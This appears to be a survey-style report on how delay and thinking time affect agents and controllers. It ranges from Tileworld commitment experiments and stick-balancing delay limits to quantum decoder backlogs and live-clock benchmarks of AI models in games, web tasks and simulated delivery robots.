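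The best results came from bold agents that replanned only after selected events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared or a nearer one appeared. These events are most likely to change the agent's choice, so a new plan is likely to be worth the delay. The agent spends no time planning between these events. This works as long as noticing an event takes much less time than making a plan, which was true on the grid but may not be for an agent that needs long thought to recognise that something important has happened.

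*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The agent had to refuel, could stockpile tiles and scored more if its tiles matched the shape of the hole, so it had more to think about. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials per combination. The most committed agent scored significantly better than the least committed one at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

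The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. In a slow world the agent has few new options to consider and enough time to consider them, so commitment helps little. As the world speeds up, reconsidering wastes more time, but a committed agent also misses more opportunities. Each missed opportunity matters more because the agent completes fewer tasks. In the fastest world, the committed agent and the one that reconsidered both failed at nearly everything.

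Less committed agents never did better than more committed ones, although they sometimes did in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. This may be because Pollack's method lets a sufficiently important new option override the current plan, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to important events.

### Uncertain deadlines and the cost of scheduling

Dean and Boddy's robot knows each decision's performance profile and when each object will leave the belt, and its scheduling takes no noticeable time. They thought uncertainty about arrival times would be manageable in many realistic problems. They were less hopeful about decisions that depend on one another, because the robot can then no longer add up the value of each.

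An agent that schedules its own thinking has to use the same hardware for both the scheduling and the thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect control of one's reasoning will often do worse than no control, because it takes too much computation, but that a little control can do better than either. A slow mind also schedules slowly, so the delay from scheduling grows with the mind's slowdown factor.

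Deciding how long to think is harder still when plans can expire. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a traveller who can take a taxi or a bus to the airport. A plan that uses the bus is worthless unless the traveller finishes making it before the bus leaves. Suppose that two half-finished plans each need another five minutes of thought, and that both expire in six. An agent that divides its time evenly between them will complete neither. The first four minutes spent on a plan achieve nothing without the fifth, so the returns on thinking are not diminishing.

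Shperberg and colleagues proved that finding the best schedule for such plans is NP-hard even if the agent knows every deadline, so no known efficient method always finds it. They therefore tried a greedy rule. For each plan, the scheduler calculates which run length would lower the probability of failure most per unit of time. It gives the next slice of time to the plan with the highest rate, then repeats the calculation. The rule can also include a bonus for early deadlines, but it worked best in their tests without one.

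They compared this rule with a version of the backward schedule. With known deadlines, the greedy rule found a plan in time in 82% of runs on average and the backward schedule in 78%. With uncertain deadlines, the greedy rule's success rate fell to 73% and the backward schedule's to 41%, no better than choosing plans at random. So the backward schedule, which works very well for a belt that runs to a timetable, is evidently a poor method when the agent has to guess when its opportunities will end.

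All these agents finish a plan before they start to carry it out. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* that, under strong time pressure, an agent does better if it can start acting before its plan is complete.

### Choosing how long a language model reasons

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing pieces of text called reasoning tokens. Stopping this reasoning early is a natural way to turn such a model into an anytime algorithm. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) describes how to measure its performance profile. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off after a chosen number of tokens and asks the model for a final answer based on the reasoning so far. Repeating this at several cut-off points and averaging the scores over many problems gives quality as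 a function of thinking time.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models broadly behave as the theory requires. In mathematics and programming, their answers were better when the interruption came later in the reasoning. But some models continued to reason inside the answer, so interrupting them saved less time than it seemed to. When the experimenters told models to hurry on hard problems instead of cutting them off, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a poor answer. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) showed that varying the thinking budget during training can bring models closer to what the theory requires.

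A profile averaged over many problems can only provide a fixed thinking budget, but a good stopping rule adapts to the current problem. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives such a rule using Russell and Wefald's approach. The model reasons for another step only if, given the current state of its reasoning, the step's value outweighs the resources it uses.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small program to make this judgement from the text alone. The program reads the reasoning as it appears and decides at regular checkpoints whether to wait or stop. During training, it earns a reward if the action chosen at that point matches the one the model would have chosen after reasoning in full. Each checkpoint of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99. If the probability of a match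 is p₁ at checkpoint t₁ and p₂ at a later checkpoint t₂, waiting is worthwhile when

(ln p₂ − ln p₁)/(t₂ − t₁) ≥ −ln γ

This is the condition from the illustrative model, with checkpoints in place of seconds and −ln γ in place of L. At γ = 0.99, the agent should keep thinking only if the probability of a match grows by at least about 1% per checkpoint.

In a simulated online shop, one model completed 43.0% of its tasks with full reasoning, using nearly 6,000 reasoning tokens per task. With Oh and Lee's method, it completed 42.8% with 42% fewer tokens. A fixed budget that used about as many tokens as their method achieved only 39.0%, so choosing when to think longer produced much of the benefit. However, the shop did not change while the model reasoned. The discount penalized token use, but the experiment did not test how well the method would work if products sold out in the meantime. The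 training also rewards agreement with the full reasoning, even when that reasoning is wrong.

An average profile can also overstate the benefit of thinking when there is a deadline. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had a language model accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample. They scored each answer by how much better it was than rejection, with accepting a sample that is certain to be good worth 1.

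With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, answers produced with reasoning were worth about 0.05 on average when they arrived in time, and the late ones would have been worth about 0.25. The model tended to reason longest when reasoning helped most. Answers with more than 400 reasoning tokens would have been worth 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time.

Someone who measured punctuality and quality separately would multiply the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of all answers. If every answer is valid, this overstates the value delivered by

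share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

Suppose half the answers arrive too late to use. The late answers would have been worth 0.35 each if on time, and the on-time ones are worth 0.05. Multiplying the average value of an answer (0.2) by the share that arrive on time (0.5) predicts 0.1 per decision, but the system gets only 0.025. In the experiment, this calculation suggested that reasoning would do about as well as answering immediately, but reasoning delivered less than half as much value. A repeat with 300 new decisions again found the overestimate, but did not confirm that reasoning does worse than answering immediately, so the size of the penalty for reasoning is less certain than the flaw in the calculation.

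How much thinking an agent can do in a given number of seconds also depends on how busy its hardware is. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a model on a single chip from 8 to 56, the model's total output tripled, but the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent that shares its hardware therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of its own speed, but language models often misjudge how much time they have.

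## How much delay can a control task survive?

In a control task, a person or machine repeatedly measures something and corrects it. A late correction can do harm because it fits a situation that has passed, whereas a late answer in the simulated laboratory was useless but harmless. A slow controller may act on old information. Separately, it may receive information faster than it can process it.

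### When a correction makes things worse

Suppose a technician has to keep a tank of water at a set temperature. The water is one degree too warm and would stay that way if left alone. Every minute, the technician reads a thermometer and heats or cools the water by the full error it shows. If the readings are current, one correction is enough. If they are two minutes old, the technician cools the water three times before seeing that the first correction worked, and by then it is two degrees too cold. The technician then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow. After eight minutes the water is four degrees too warm, and after twelve it is seven degrees too cold.

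A technician who corrects only a quarter of the error each minute will bring the water to the right temperature, even with the same delayed readings. This works because the tank stays at its current temperature until someone changes it. In such a system, a controller can cope with any delay by making its corrections small enough, as long as it's acceptable to reach the target slowly.

This does not work for balancing an upright pole, because any tilt grows by itself. Small corrections are too weak to stop the fall, and large ones based on old information overshoot.

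### The limit for an unstable system

The simplest model of such a system is x'' = ax, where x is the distance from balance, x'' is the acceleration and the positive number a measures how strongly the system accelerates away from balance. Without correction, a small error eventually grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/√a seconds.

A standard way to control it is proportional-derivative (PD) control, which pushes back in proportion to the position and the speed. If the controller's information is τ seconds old, the equation becomes

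x''(t) = a x(t) − p x(t − τ) − d x'(t − τ)

where p and d, the gains, set how strongly the controller responds to position and speed. For slow movements, the old position is roughly x − τx' + (τ²/2)x'' and the old speed is roughly x' − τx''. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

(1 − dτ + pτ²/2) x'' + (d − pτ) x' + (p − a) x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, and the system settles at its balance point if all three brackets are positive. That sets three conditions:

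- p > a, because the push must overcome the tendency to fall.
- d > pτ, because the response to speed must make up for the age of the position reading.
- dτ < 1 + pτ²/2, because the speed reading is old too, so a very strong response to it overshoots.

The last two conditions are compatible only if p is less than 2/τ². Since p must also exceed a, the controller can satisfy all three only if

τ < √(2/a)

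The approximation ignores fast wobbles, but Stepan (2009) obtained the same limit from the full equation in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*. No choice of gains stabilises the system if the delay exceeds this limit. Stepan also gives a way to find the limit without knowing *a*, by timing one full swing of the same object hung upside down and dividing by π√2, or about 4.4.

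For a simple pendulum, a weight on a light rod of length l, a is g/l, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The longest tolerable delay is therefore √(2l/g), the formula in *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021), which is also the time a stone takes to fall a distance l. This delay is 0.45 seconds for a 1-metre pole and 0.23 seconds for a 25-centimetre one. A controller that takes 19 seconds to answer, as some current AI models do, would need a pole about 1.8 kilometres long.

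### What people can balance

For an ordinary stick, with its weight spread along its length, the shortest length that PD control can balance is (3/4)gτ², where τ is the delay and the hand is much heavier than the stick. Stepan's example gives a delay limit of about 0.1 seconds for a 0.3-metre stick, but it leaves out the mass of the hand. With a heavy hand, the limit is about 0.2 seconds.

*Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (Milton, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) compared this kind of limit with human performance. The researchers trained students to balance sticks on a fingertip while seated, and studied six who became experts after 10 to 85 days of practice. To measure the delay, they had three of the experts wear glasses that went dark for half a second. The first corrective movement came about 0.23 seconds after the view returned.

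At that delay, the formula gives 0.39 metres as the shortest stick that can be balanced. All six experts could balance sticks of that length for four minutes, and two managed 0.32 metres. Nobody could balance a stick shorter than 0.2 metres. The two best performers therefore did slightly better than simple PD control allows, which suggests that they were doing more than reacting to old information.

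All 27 beginners in *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) needed a longer stick than the formula gives. They balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. Their own delay averaged 0.27 seconds and the equipment added 0.12. The experimenters added up to 0.3 seconds more, in steps of 0.05, and looked for the shortest stick each person could keep upright for 20 seconds. For most participants, this length grew roughly as the square of the total delay, as the theory predicts. For the average participant, the formula gives 1.1 metres with no added delay and 3.5 metres with the full 0.3 seconds.

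One reason is that the formula assumes perfect gains. At the limit, only one combination of p and d works, and the slightest error in either makes the stick fall. In an example by Kovacs and colleagues, allowing for a 10% error in the response to the angle raises the length of the shortest stick that can be balanced from 0.71 to 1.67 metres. For a stick of fixed length, this reduces the maximum delay to about two thirds of the theoretical value.

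The minimum stick length grows with the square of the delay. A mind with the experts' reactions, slowed by a factor of 1,000, would respond after 230 seconds and need a stick a million times as long as theirs, nearly 390 kilometres.

Part of the human delay comes from vision. Leong and Doyle (2016) suggest a demonstration in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*. A hand shaken in front of the eyes blurs, but it looks much sharper if the hand stays still and the head shakes equally fast. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but a reflex with very little delay compensates for head movements, while following the hand depends on slower visual processing. Stepan mentions that balancing a pencil on a knife held in the mouth also shortens the delay.

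### What prediction can and cannot do

A controller that knows its information is old can try to work out the present situation. Milton and colleagues describe this method, called predictor feedback, as

predicted state now = old state carried forward by a model + effect of the commands sent since then

It requires an accurate model of the system, a known delay and a record of the controller's own recent commands. Without the record, the controller would make the technician's mistake of repeating corrections that have not yet taken effect.

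A cruder prediction assumes the speed has stayed constant and adds the old speed times the delay to the old position. Stepan showed that this doesn't guarantee balance. It amounts to PD control with p = a and d = aτ, which narrowly fails the first two conditions above.

Good prediction can make a control task tolerate delays well beyond the PD limit. According to *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019), prediction can control unstable systems even when the delay is large, but most published designs assume the exact delay is known. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because its delay changes with the length of its reasoning. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows that when the model of the system is imperfect, the delay that prediction was supposed to remove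 reappears in the controlled system.

Even perfect prediction has a cost. Leong and Doyle proved a lower bound on how much a controller must amplify errors in its measurements in the worst case:

worst-case amplification ≥ e^(√a × τ)

The bound holds however the controller makes its decisions. During the delay, any error in the last measurement grows at the system's own rate, and no calculation can recover information missing from the measurement. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, which Leong and Doyle consider typical for people, the bound is about 2.6 for a 1-metre simple pendulum and 6.5 for a 25-centimetre one.

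At the PD limit, the bound is 4.1 for every system. At ten times that delay, it is 1.4 million. For a controller balancing a 1-metre pole with a 19-second delay, it is nearly 10^26, so in theory a measurement error the width of an atom would grow far larger than the solar system. Prediction therefore helps a controller that is slightly too slow for an unstable system, but barely helps one that is forty times too slow.

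It is uncertain how much people rely on prediction when they balance a stick. Milton and colleagues found that their experts' results best matched a controller that also responds to acceleration, which Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018) estimated increases the tolerable delay by about 40%. But human vision is poor at detecting changes in acceleration, so Milton and colleagues thought prediction was more likely. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* found that people who balanced a stick by moving a cart along a rail used delayed feedback without prediction. The paper suggests that people may need prediction only when much of the sensory information is missing.

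The argument that people use prediction to balance a stick on a fingertip also depends on the exact delay. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.08 to 0.22 seconds. If the two best experts had a delay of 0.2 seconds, PD control could in principle have balanced their 0.32-metre sticks without prediction.

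### When work arrives faster than it is done

In all these examples the delay stays about the same from one correction to the next. It grows without end if data arrives faster than the controller can process it:

backlog = (arrival rate − processing rate) × time

If a machine receives ten messages a minute but can read only eight, its answers come later and later, even though its reading speed stays the same. After an hour it has 120 unread messages, and a new one waits 15 minutes. After a day it has 2,880, and a new one waits six hours.

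A second machine of the same kind would clear the backlog, but it would not make a pole-balancer react sooner. Another solution is to throw data away. A driving system that falls behind can skip old camera images, since the newest one shows where the road is now. Skipping doesn't work when every piece of data matters.

### Weather forecasting

Working alone, Richardson would have fallen further behind the weather with every forecast he calculated. In an extract from his 1922 book, on ENS's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, he estimated that keeping pace would take 64,000 people, 32 for each of 2,000 columns of air. He thought that a practised person might work ten times faster than he had.

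Richardson imagined human computers in a hall with a map of the world on its walls, each working on one part of the map. They would pass results to neighbouring regions on illuminated signs. From a pulpit in the middle, a supervisor would shine a rosy light on any region that was running ahead and a blue light on any that had fallen behind. The supervisor was necessary because each region's next step used its neighbours' results, so one slow region would eventually hold up all the others.

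ENIAC only just kept pace with the weather. Much of its time went on handling some 100,000 punched cards, and arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Over the four forecasts, it performed about a million multiplications and divisions, an average of only three a second. Charney and colleagues estimated that a better routine could halve the computing time for each forecast to 12 hours. They thought a computer then under construction at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton would need only half an hour, even with a finer grid.

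Computing speed soon stopped limiting forecasts of this kind. According to *the first numerical weather prediction on eniac* (2011), Peter Lynch of University College Dublin repeated the ENIAC calculation on a mobile phone in less than a second, at least 86,400 times as fast as ENIAC. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 and trained on past weather records, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, more than 14,000 times faster than the weather unfolds.

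Weather forecasts have improved far more slowly than computers. ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022) estimates that their useful range has grown by about one day per decade. The atmosphere is unstable, like the balanced pole, so small errors in today's measurements grow into large errors in next week's forecast. A faster computer can finish the forecast sooner or use a finer grid, but it can't supply missing measurements.

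### Quantum error correction

In a quantum computer, a backlog can be much worse than a growing pile of messages. The computer's basic units, qubits, are so prone to error that the machine must check them continually. A conventional computer program called a decoder uses the results to work out which errors have occurred. *TCBP-JOBS* (2026) gives the time between rounds of checks as about a microsecond for qubits made from superconducting circuits, and up to a few milliseconds for trapped ions or neutral atoms.

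For many operations the decoder can lag behind, because the computer only needs to keep a record of the errors and can take them into account later. But general quantum algorithms also need operations such as the T gate, after which the machine must know the decoder's result before it can choose the next step. The physicist Barbara Terhal showed what happens if the decoder is too slow for this. *NISQ+* (2020) works through the argument using the ratio

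f = rate at which the checks produce data ÷ rate at which the decoder processes it

Suppose f is greater than 1. When the computer reaches a T gate, it has to wait while the decoder processes the accumulated data, which takes f times as long as the checks took to produce it. The checks continue during the wait because the qubits can still go wrong, and they produce f times as much data as before. The decoder must process this data before the computer can get past the next T gate, so the next wait is f times longer. By the k-th T gate, the wait has grown by a factor of f^k. *Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* (2022) gives Terhal's result as a lower bound on the running time, proportional to f^k for an algorithm that needs k such steps in sequence.

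A decoder that is only slightly too slow can therefore make a long calculation impossible. Suppose f is 1.1 and the first block of data took ten microseconds to produce. The wait is 0.14 seconds at the 100th T gate, 32 minutes at the 200th and about ten months at the 300th. The backlog still grows at a steady rate in real time, as the messages did, but the computer completes fewer and fewer steps each hour because it spends nearly all its time waiting for the decoder to process data produced during earlier waits.

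The same decoder could be adequate for another job. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) notes that if the computer only stores information or runs operations that don't depend on decoded results, slow decoding mainly delays later analysis. A temporary backlog is also acceptable, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), if the decoder can clear it before the next T gate.

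Parallel hardware can prevent the exponential slowdown. *Parallel window decoding* divides the data stream into sections and decodes many of them at once, which raises throughput. But each result still takes time to arrive. *FPGA-tailored algorithms for real-time decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2025) points out that this latency sets a minimum slowdown even without a backlog, because the computer must pause at every step that depends on a decoded result.

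Designers can also trade accuracy for speed. *NISQ+* proposed an approximate decoder that never took more than 20 nanoseconds in its tests. *How to choose a decoder for a fault-tolerant quantum computer?* (2023) describes stopping a decoder after a fixed time, as with an anytime algorithm. One way to set the limit is to make the decoder as likely to run out of time as it would be to give a wrong answer with no limit. A longer limit makes each result more reliable but gives the qubits more time to develop errors while they wait.

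Real decoders have already kept pace with small experiments. *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) reported an average decoding time of less than a microsecond per round, faster than the checks produced new data. This is strong evidence that a backlog would not build up in an experiment of that size, but each round is harder to decode on larger machines. An average can also hide occasional long delays. *TCBP-JOBS*, which presents a decoder for graphics processing units, stresses that a single slow result holds up every operation that depends on it.

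### How fast different tasks change

The times in the table below range from a nanosecond to decades. For the sticks and poles, the figure is the longest delay at which PD control can still keep them balanced. For quantum computers, it is the time between rounds of data. The decoder must process rounds as fast as they arrive, although each result may take longer. The weather figure is the time step that Charney and colleagues chose after finding that steps of one, two and three hours gave practically identical forecasts. The climate figure is the period over which the World Meteorological Organization averages the weather to describe a normal climate.

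The experts' delay of 0.23 seconds becomes almost four minutes at a slowdown factor of 1,000. That is much shorter than the three-hour weather step but longer than every time listed above that step in the table.

| What changes | Time scale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chip's circuits reach the next clock tick | about 1 nanosecond | Erdil |
| A superconducting quantum computer produces a new round of checks | about 1 microsecond | *TCBP-JOBS* |
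| A trapped-ion or neutral-atom quantum computer does the same | up to a few milliseconds | *TCBP-JOBS* |
| A digital robot controller takes its next reading | milliseconds | Stepan |
| A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres | 0.1 seconds | distance ÷ speed |
| A 0.3-metre stick on a heavy hand passes the PD limit | 0.2 seconds | formula in Kovacs and colleagues |
| A 1-metre pole with its weight at the top passes the PD limit | 0.45 seconds | formula in Stepan |
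| Large weather systems move enough to need a new calculation step | 3 hours | Charney and colleagues |
| The average weather of a region changes | 30 years | World Meteorological Organization |

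## How do current AI models perform when the world does not wait?

A formula gives the longest delay at which a controller can still balance a stick or a pendulum. Most tasks that people give to AI models have no such formula, so researchers measure the effect of delay by running the same task in two ways and comparing the scores. With a paused clock, the task stops while the model thinks, and with a live clock, it continues.

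### Scoring an answer against the present

An early version of this test dealt with driving. Programs that find cars and pedestrians in video are normally scored against the image they analysed. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) instead scored them against the street as it was when the answer was needed. At every moment it used the program's latest finished answer, however old the image behind it. An answer that took 200 milliseconds therefore lost marks for every car that had moved in the meantime.

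On city driving video with 30 images a second, average precision, the standard score for object detection, fell from 38.0 to 6.2 when processing delay was counted. Li and colleagues raised the score to 17.8 by tracking objects between images, forecasting where they would be when the answer was ready, and choosing which images to analyse. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics processors raised it only to 20.3, because each image still took as long to analyse.

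The best detector under this scoring was intermediate in both speed and accuracy. A program could also improve its score by waiting for a new image instead of immediately analysing the latest one. Suppose an image arrives every 33 milliseconds and takes 63 to analyse. When the program finishes the first image, the newest one available is 30 milliseconds old, and another will arrive in about 4. If the program starts at once, its next answer will describe the street as it was 93 milliseconds earlier. If it waits for the new image, the answer will come about 4 milliseconds later but be only 63 milliseconds out of date.

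*Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended this scoring to programs that locate objects in three dimensions, with delays that vary at random.

### From old video games to live websites

In a video game, unlike in street monitoring, a late response affects what happens next. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) had models play ten games, mostly well-known 1990s titles such as *Doom II*, using only the picture on the screen. The games kept running while the models thought, so their actions often came too late to fit the situation. The best two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged 0.48% completion across the ten games. Each reached only the first checkpoint of a single game, 4.8% of the way through it.

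The best score was 1.6% when the games paused while the model was thinking. This is weak evidence that pausing helped, because only three of the ten test games had a paused version. A model that scored 4.8% on one game and zero on the rest would average 1.6% over three games but only 0.48% over ten. The models played so badly that it hardly mattered whether the games paused.

By October 2026 some models did well with the clock paused, which made the effect of delay easier to see. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 30 web tasks and 20 games. One web task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and one game is to steer a moving snake to five apples. Once a second, the test provides a new screenshot with the clickable elements marked. The model responds with one action, such as a click, a key press or a wait, and misses any screenshots that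 appear while it is thinking.

With the clock live, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed at most 44% of the tasks in a run, and it completed 36% of them in all three attempts. It took about four seconds per decision. Tang and colleagues did not test Astra with the clock paused, but they tested six other models both ways. Two of these completed less than half as many tasks when the clock was live. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 70% to 14%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 70% to 24%.

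### Slow servers or long answers

A test run in real time measures two causes of delay together. The model may reason at length when it should act, which is a fault in its judgement of time. The servers may also take several seconds to return even a short answer, depending on the hardware, the network and the number of other users.

To separate the two, Tang and colleagues added a token clock. It ignores real time and moves the task forward according to how many tokens the model writes, including its reasoning:

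delay in seconds = tokens written ÷ 64

An action with a sentence or two of reasoning is about 64 tokens, which counts as one second whatever hardware the model runs on. An answer of 640 tokens counts as ten seconds. The time taken to send the request and process the screenshot doesn't count.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
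| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Scores drop from the paused clock to the token clock because the models write many tokens. They drop further on the live clock, mostly because of serving. At low effort, Gemini lost 6 points to writing tokens and 26 to serving, so better servers would help it far more than shorter reasoning. At high effort, it lost 36 points to writing tokens and only 10 to serving. Opus shows the same pattern.

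This subtraction is rough. It depends on the chosen rate of 64 tokens a second, which matters more for some models than for others. At low effort, Opus completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens a second and 56% at 128, while Gemini stayed between 54% and 58%. Real servers can also be faster than the token clock. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), Gemini wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds, which the token clock would have counted as 23.5 seconds. And with 50 tasks, each task changes a score by two percentage points.

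### More reasoning, or a quicker model

Higher reasoning effort improved the results of all six models tested with the clock paused. When Tang and colleagues tested nine models with the clock running, six did worse at high effort than at low effort, averaged over three runs, and the other three gained less than 1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most, falling from 18.0% to 10.7%.

Kimi K3's results show that serving speed can determine whether more reasoning helps a model. Under the token clock, which counts time at 64 tokens a second, higher reasoning effort raised its success rate from 24% to 36%. Under the live clock, which counts the delay that users of the service actually experience, higher effort lengthened its average decision from 5.0 to 7.2 seconds and cut its success rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

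A fast model avoids this problem, but it still has to make good decisions. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for live conversation, took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort. It completed only 16% of the tasks whether the clock was running or paused, so delay did not lower its overall completion rate.

The fastest model, Jev 1.13, is a decision model, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text. It took 0.47 seconds per decision but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. Jev cannot read images, so Tang and colleagues ran it only on the web tasks, and its percentages appear to include the games as failures. If so, its average success rate on the web tasks alone would be about 20%. Astra averaged 52% on those tasks but took more than eight times as long per decision.

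### What went wrong

Tang and colleagues had a judge model read the records of the live attempts and assign one main cause to each failure. Of the 2,326 failures it labelled, 41% were errors of timing:

- In 19% of the failures, the model reasoned for too long. In the Gomoku game, Gemini noted that it had ten seconds to move, then kept rechecking coordinates until the time ran out.
- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted. Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear pavement to the right, waited for one second and crashed.
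- In 9%, it missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises on a booking site, but an incoming order reopened one of them, and the model moved on without closing it again.

The judge counted slow servers separately, among the 20.6% of failures in which the attempt ended unfinished. Another 15.8% of failures came from clicking or typing in the wrong place.

A fast model can still misjudge when to act. Three of the models, Jev, OpenAI Decisions and Gemini 3.8 Live, had a fixed, low reasoning effort. Reasoning for too long accounted for only 0.7% of their failures, but wrong choices between acting and waiting accounted for 26.1%, at least twice the share for the other models.

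These percentages depend on the judgments of GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test. It assigned a single cause even where several contributed, and left 9% of the failures unlabeled because the evidence was unclear.

### People on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, with five attempting each task. In the games, the people succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, they succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Their success rate over all 50 tasks works out to about 33%, below Astra's 43%.

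The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. In a game of reflexes, that difference is enough to explain much of the result. On the web tasks, which have detailed and unfamiliar rules, a model that takes four seconds per click can finish before a person who must keep checking the instructions. The participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so reading speed alone does not explain their poor results. People who used such sites every day would probably have done better.

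Some of the gap between people and models in games also comes from how the test shows the game to the models. A person sees continuous motion, while a model gets at most one image a second. If an enemy changes direction between two images, even an instant answer would come too late. Pausing the clock does not remove this limit, because a full second of the game still passes after each action.

### A strong reasoner against a fast one

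*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a separate benchmark with almost the same name. It has 180 tasks in six games, and 60 of them serve as the final test. The model reads a text description of the game and chooses among legal actions. Until its choice takes effect, the game keeps applying the previous action, so a running Mario keeps running.

Pan and colleagues measured the age of each action as well as the latency of each response. The action age is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect:

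action age = latency of the response + time the action then waits for its turn

In one game of Snake, the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. The model chose a left turn that was safe when it received the observation, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer, and by then the snake had moved down a square. The turn could take effect only at the next step, and it led the snake into a deadly decoy. If the observation came right at the start of a step, the turn took effect 1.33 seconds later. If the model had answered 160 milliseconds sooner, the snake would have turned in time.

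The main comparison was between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took 19 seconds per response on average, and Jev, which took 0.52 seconds. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target for the game, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
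| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.51 | 28.3 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1-sol was better than Jev in five of the six games with the clock paused, but Jev was better in all six with the clock live. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol ate about 36 pieces of food per game with the clock paused, but only one piece in ten games with the clock live. Jev lost about half of its average score. It lost nothing in Bird, perhaps because the model chooses a schedule of flaps in advance, and the schedule keeps running while the model decides on the next one.

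Pan and colleagues also ran the games at twice the normal live speed, which affects a player much like doubling its latency. Jev's average fell by another half, to 6.6. GPT-6.1-sol's hardly changed, because it was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

As on Tang and colleagues' tasks, speed alone was not enough to do well. All ten decision models averaged less than a second per answer, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The lowest scorer, Open-Jev-2B, answered in 0.41 seconds and did barely better than GPT-6.1-sol, which had a 19-second delay. No model scored above 16.62 without help, but written advice that GPT-6.1-sol prepared between games later raised Jev's average to 24.19.

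StartLux 27B had the top score and was one of the slowest decision models at 0.82 seconds. The smaller StartLux 4B took 0.28 seconds and scored 12.22. The larger model was much better at Tetris (33.1 against 7.9) but much worse at Snake (2.4 against 21.5). In Snake it typically took 0.86 seconds to answer, longer than the snake takes to move a square. As with the programs that watch traffic, the best model uses the available time without exceeding it, and that time differs from game to game.

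The scores probably overstate how well the models would perform in the real world. Reading a text description spares them the time and mistakes involved in interpreting images, which a robot or a driver would have to do. Some games also ran slower than usual, with Temple at 30% to 70% of its original speed. The latencies include network delays, so GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds depends on the service as well as the model.

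### Robots in simulated streets

A robot that decides slowly can hurt someone even if it completes its task. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on guiding a delivery agent through a simulated city with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. Each model followed the same 36 routes with the clock paused while it decided and with the clock running.

| Result in the most crowded streets | Paused clock | Live clock |
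|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety incident | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| of which while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
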